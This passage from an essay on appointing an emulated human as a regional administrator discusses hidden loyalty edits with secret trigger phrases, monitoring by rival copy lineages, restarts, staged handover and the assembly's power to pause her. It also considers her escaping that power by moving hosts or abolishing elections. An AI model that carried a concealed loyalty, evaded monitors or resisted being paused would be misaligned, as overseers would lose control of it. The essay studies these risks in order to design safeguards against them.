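A dishonest laboratory could make the administrator more obedient without mentioning obedience in its specification. Suppose the assembly approves an edit to make her fairer, and the staff look for the relevant connections by showing hundreds of examples of unfair conduct to copies of her. If the laboratory's critics are the wrongdoers in most of these examples, the edit may leave her suspicious of critics. The staff could also strengthen her gratitude, which Persson and Savulescu count as part of justice, knowing that she will feel most grateful to the people who woke her. Bostrom and Shulman warn of a similar danger from governments, which might coerce people into changes that instil loyalty to the existing authorities.

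In most decisions, a ruler loyal to the laboratory that edited her would act the same as a fair one. Both would refuse a builder's bribe and apologize to a nurse. They would differ when fairness went against the laboratory's interests. If auditors found that the laboratory had overcharged the region, a fair ruler would demand the money back, as she would from any contractor, while a loyal one would find reasons to wait and might sincerely think they were good. A fair ruler would also let a rival laboratory inspect her, and would leave office if a party hostile to the laboratory won an election.

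Independent testers could give matched copies of the administrator the same evidence of fraud, naming the laboratory's director in one version and a stranger in the other. Suppose the edited copies prosecute the stranger 80 times in 100 and the director 50 times, while the unedited copies prosecute the stranger 80 times and the director 75 times. The unedited administrator is already slightly lenient toward someone she knows, and the edit has widened the gap from 5 cases to 30. The testers would still miss a loyalty that appeared only on a signal, such as a phrase the director planned to say to her once she was in office, even if they kept the stories secret from the laboratory.

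A moral edit that did nothing could still help a bad ruler. Sparrow fears that authoritarians would use a bogus science of moral enhancement as cover for their rule, and that nobody could easily disprove their claim to be better people, because people disagree so much about moral conduct. He compares this with the astronomers who for years saw the canals they expected to see on Mars. He thinks that if enhancement worked, enhanced people might have a genuine claim to more power, like the Guardians Plato wanted as rulers. Whether or not it works, a region that required a moral edit for high office would let the laboratory decide who could run against the administrator, so unedited people should remain eligible.

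### One mind in ten thousand posts

Suppose one in a hundred candidates who pass every test has a hidden flaw that would lead them to help cancel an election. If the region fills 10,000 posts with different people, about 100 of them will have the flaw, and the other 9,900 can refuse to help. If it fills the posts with copies of one candidate, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. The expected number of flawed officials is 100 either way, but only copying could leave the region with no official willing to object.

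Copies also share weaknesses that are not moral faults. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies until an attack worked, then use it on the entire "copy clan". An auditor started from the same saved state as the official she was checking would probably accept the excuses the official had made to herself.

The region could reduce this danger by using several lineages, each consisting of all the copies of one scanned person. If there were five lineages of equal size, each with a 1 percent chance of having the flaw, the chance that at least three would have it is about one in 100,000, assuming the flaws are unrelated. If one laboratory gave all five the same edit, a mistake in the edit would be in every official, so the region would also need to use different editors or leave some lineages unedited.

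### Restarting officials to prevent drift

Even a sound mind can change in office, so Shulman proposes regularly restarting each official from the same tested state. If a region's tax inspectors were restarted every morning, they would begin each day exactly as the assembly had approved them, with no grudges from the day before and no favours to return. Restarts would also prevent officials from running for longer than the test copies had. For example, the copies might have behaved well for a year, while each official would run for no more than a day after the saved state.

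The burden of daily restarts would fall on the officials. With 10,000 posts, the region would stop 3.65 million copies each year. Shulman expects suitable people to consent, but if deleting a copy amounts to killing a person, the region would be killing millions of people a year. Bradley and Saad want AI developers to avoid both making dangerous minds and mistreating minds that matter morally. Daily restarts would reduce the danger to the public but may gravely wrong the officials. Instead of deleting used copies, the region could retire them and keep them running at a thousandth of human speed. If the computing power a copy needs is proportional to its speed and the officials work at human speed, the copies retired in the first year would need about 37 percent as much computing power as the working officials. Each later year would add the same amount.

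The work would also suffer, because an inspector with no memory of yesterday would have to learn about each case from notes. Shulman proposes saving a new state once a copy has learned the facts of a task, but that lets some drift back in. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that such an organization would also innovate much less. Copies in different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy who is best on average across jobs may be worse at each one than a specialist.

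Preventing drift also prevents moral improvement. If a government had restarted its magistrates every morning since 1850, they would still think that women should not vote. Shulman warned that restarts would also suit a permanent tyranny, in which there might be one copied official for every other resident. Dictators have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Soldiers restarted each morning from a state chosen for its obedience would be less likely to refuse, because they would never have spent a week listening to their neighbours complain. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists immortal beings and the widespread design of new beings among developments that could have extremely persistent effects, and these officials would combine the two. If the assembly allows restarts at all, the law permitting them should expire at each election,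 so that the next assembly can choose a different saved state.

### Competing institutions

Officials from rival lineages could watch one another. For treaties between states that distrust each other, Shulman proposed monitoring teams containing copies from each side, with every member able to raise the alarm independently. Messages would be short and public to make it difficult to communicate in code, and regular restarts would stop members from using what they had learned against the state they were inspecting. In the region, the governing parties, the opposition and a neighbouring region could each supply a lineage to monitor the administrator.

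Chomanski makes a broader case for competition, although his aim is to protect emulations from their makers. He doubts that a single regulator would protect them well, because interest groups could capture a licensing scheme, and he cites studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations hire competing protection agencies or choose their citizenship, so that agencies would lose clients they neglected.

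This would help the administrator more than the people she governs. She could move to another host by copying a file, while a family in a remote valley has a house, jobs and elderly parents to consider. Her freedom to leave could even endanger that family, because she could escape the assembly's power to pause her by moving to a friendly host. The region could deal with this by separating her survival from her office. Independent hosts would guarantee to keep her running, but only the assembly and the courts would control her connection to the government's computers. She would then have less reason to resist losing power, because she wouldn't fear for her life.

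Hanson puts more trust in law than in designed values. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 22*, he compares choosing future robots with choosing a country to live in. He says people want a country where they can be safe and prosper, and care much less about how its inhabitants answer surveys about their values. But he assumes that powerful minds will need law to keep the peace among themselves. A single ruler has no equals to keep the peace with, so Hanson's argument supports dividing power among several emulations better than appointing one.

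### A staged handover

The assembly could hand over power in steps, increasing the administrator's authority before it increased her speed by much. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be safer on slower computers, because its effects would be more gradual, and the region could choose to run her slowly whatever its computers could do. One possible schedule, with invented terms, is this:

| Stage | Authority | Speed | Fixed term | Her own time in the term |
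|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | None. Ministers publish her advice beside their decisions. | Human | 1 year | 1 year |
| Hospital manager | She moves beds and staff, and officials can reverse any order. | Human | 2 years | 2 years |
| Budget holder | She divides the budget, and the assembly confirms it. | 5 times human | 1 year | 5 years |
| Emergency governor | She directs the response to an epidemic, without commanding police or soldiers. | 100 times human | 2 weeks | Nearly 4 years |

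Before each stage, the laboratory would save her current state and start new test copies from it, because the original copies would become a less reliable guide to her as she gained experience in office. The new copies should experience more time than she will during the next term. Reviewers whom the laboratory neither chose nor paid would examine the results, along with private reports from her staff and old friends.

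The emulation's authority should end automatically unless the assembly renews it, so that she loses power even if the assembly is too frightened or deadlocked to act. The assembly or the courts should also be able to cut her connection to the government early, without her cooperation. They should practise this, perhaps by running the hospitals without her for one day each month, because people who have forgotten how to govern themselves cannot really dismiss her. She should never control the tools for editing herself or her overseers. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous military or security force, with active measures against coups. An emulation who commanded such a force would need the same supervision.

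### A thousand years in a one-year term

At 1,000 times human speed, a one-year term lasts 1,000 years for the administrator. If she felt seriously tempted to abolish elections only once a century in her own time, she would be tempted ten times during that term. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about whole societies. If wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital time as they have been in human time, nobody could expect to survive all those that would occur within a normal human lifespan.

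If her test copies lived for T years of their own time, and she runs at s times human speed, a certificate based on those trials covers

T / s

calendar years.

| Her speed in office | Her own time in a one-year term | How long a certificate lasts after one-year trials | How long it lasts after ten-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10 times human | 10 years | 5 weeks | 1 year |
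| 100 times human | 100 years | 3.7 days | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 times human | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours | 3.7 days |

Certifying her for a full year at top speed, 1,000 times human speed, would require test copies that had already lived for 1,000 years. Running those copies at the same speed would take the laboratory a calendar year. If she governed during that year, she would reach each age at the same time as the copies, so they could not show in advance what she would be like at that age.

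People also need time to judge the results. Suppose that reviewers need D calendar years for each retest and pause her until they finish. Her average speed is then

T / (T/s + D)

times human speed. With one-year trials, a top speed of 1,000 and two weeks for each review, the average is about 25, and she would be running for less than 3 percent of the time. A faster computer would hardly help, because the average can never exceed T/D, which is about 26 here. If the assembly let her keep governing during the review, she would live through another 38 years before anyone decided whether to renew her certificate.

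Retesting is much easier if only the copies run fast. If the administrator governs at human speed and her test copies run at 1,000 times that speed, a ten-year trial would take less than four days and would cover her next ten years in office.
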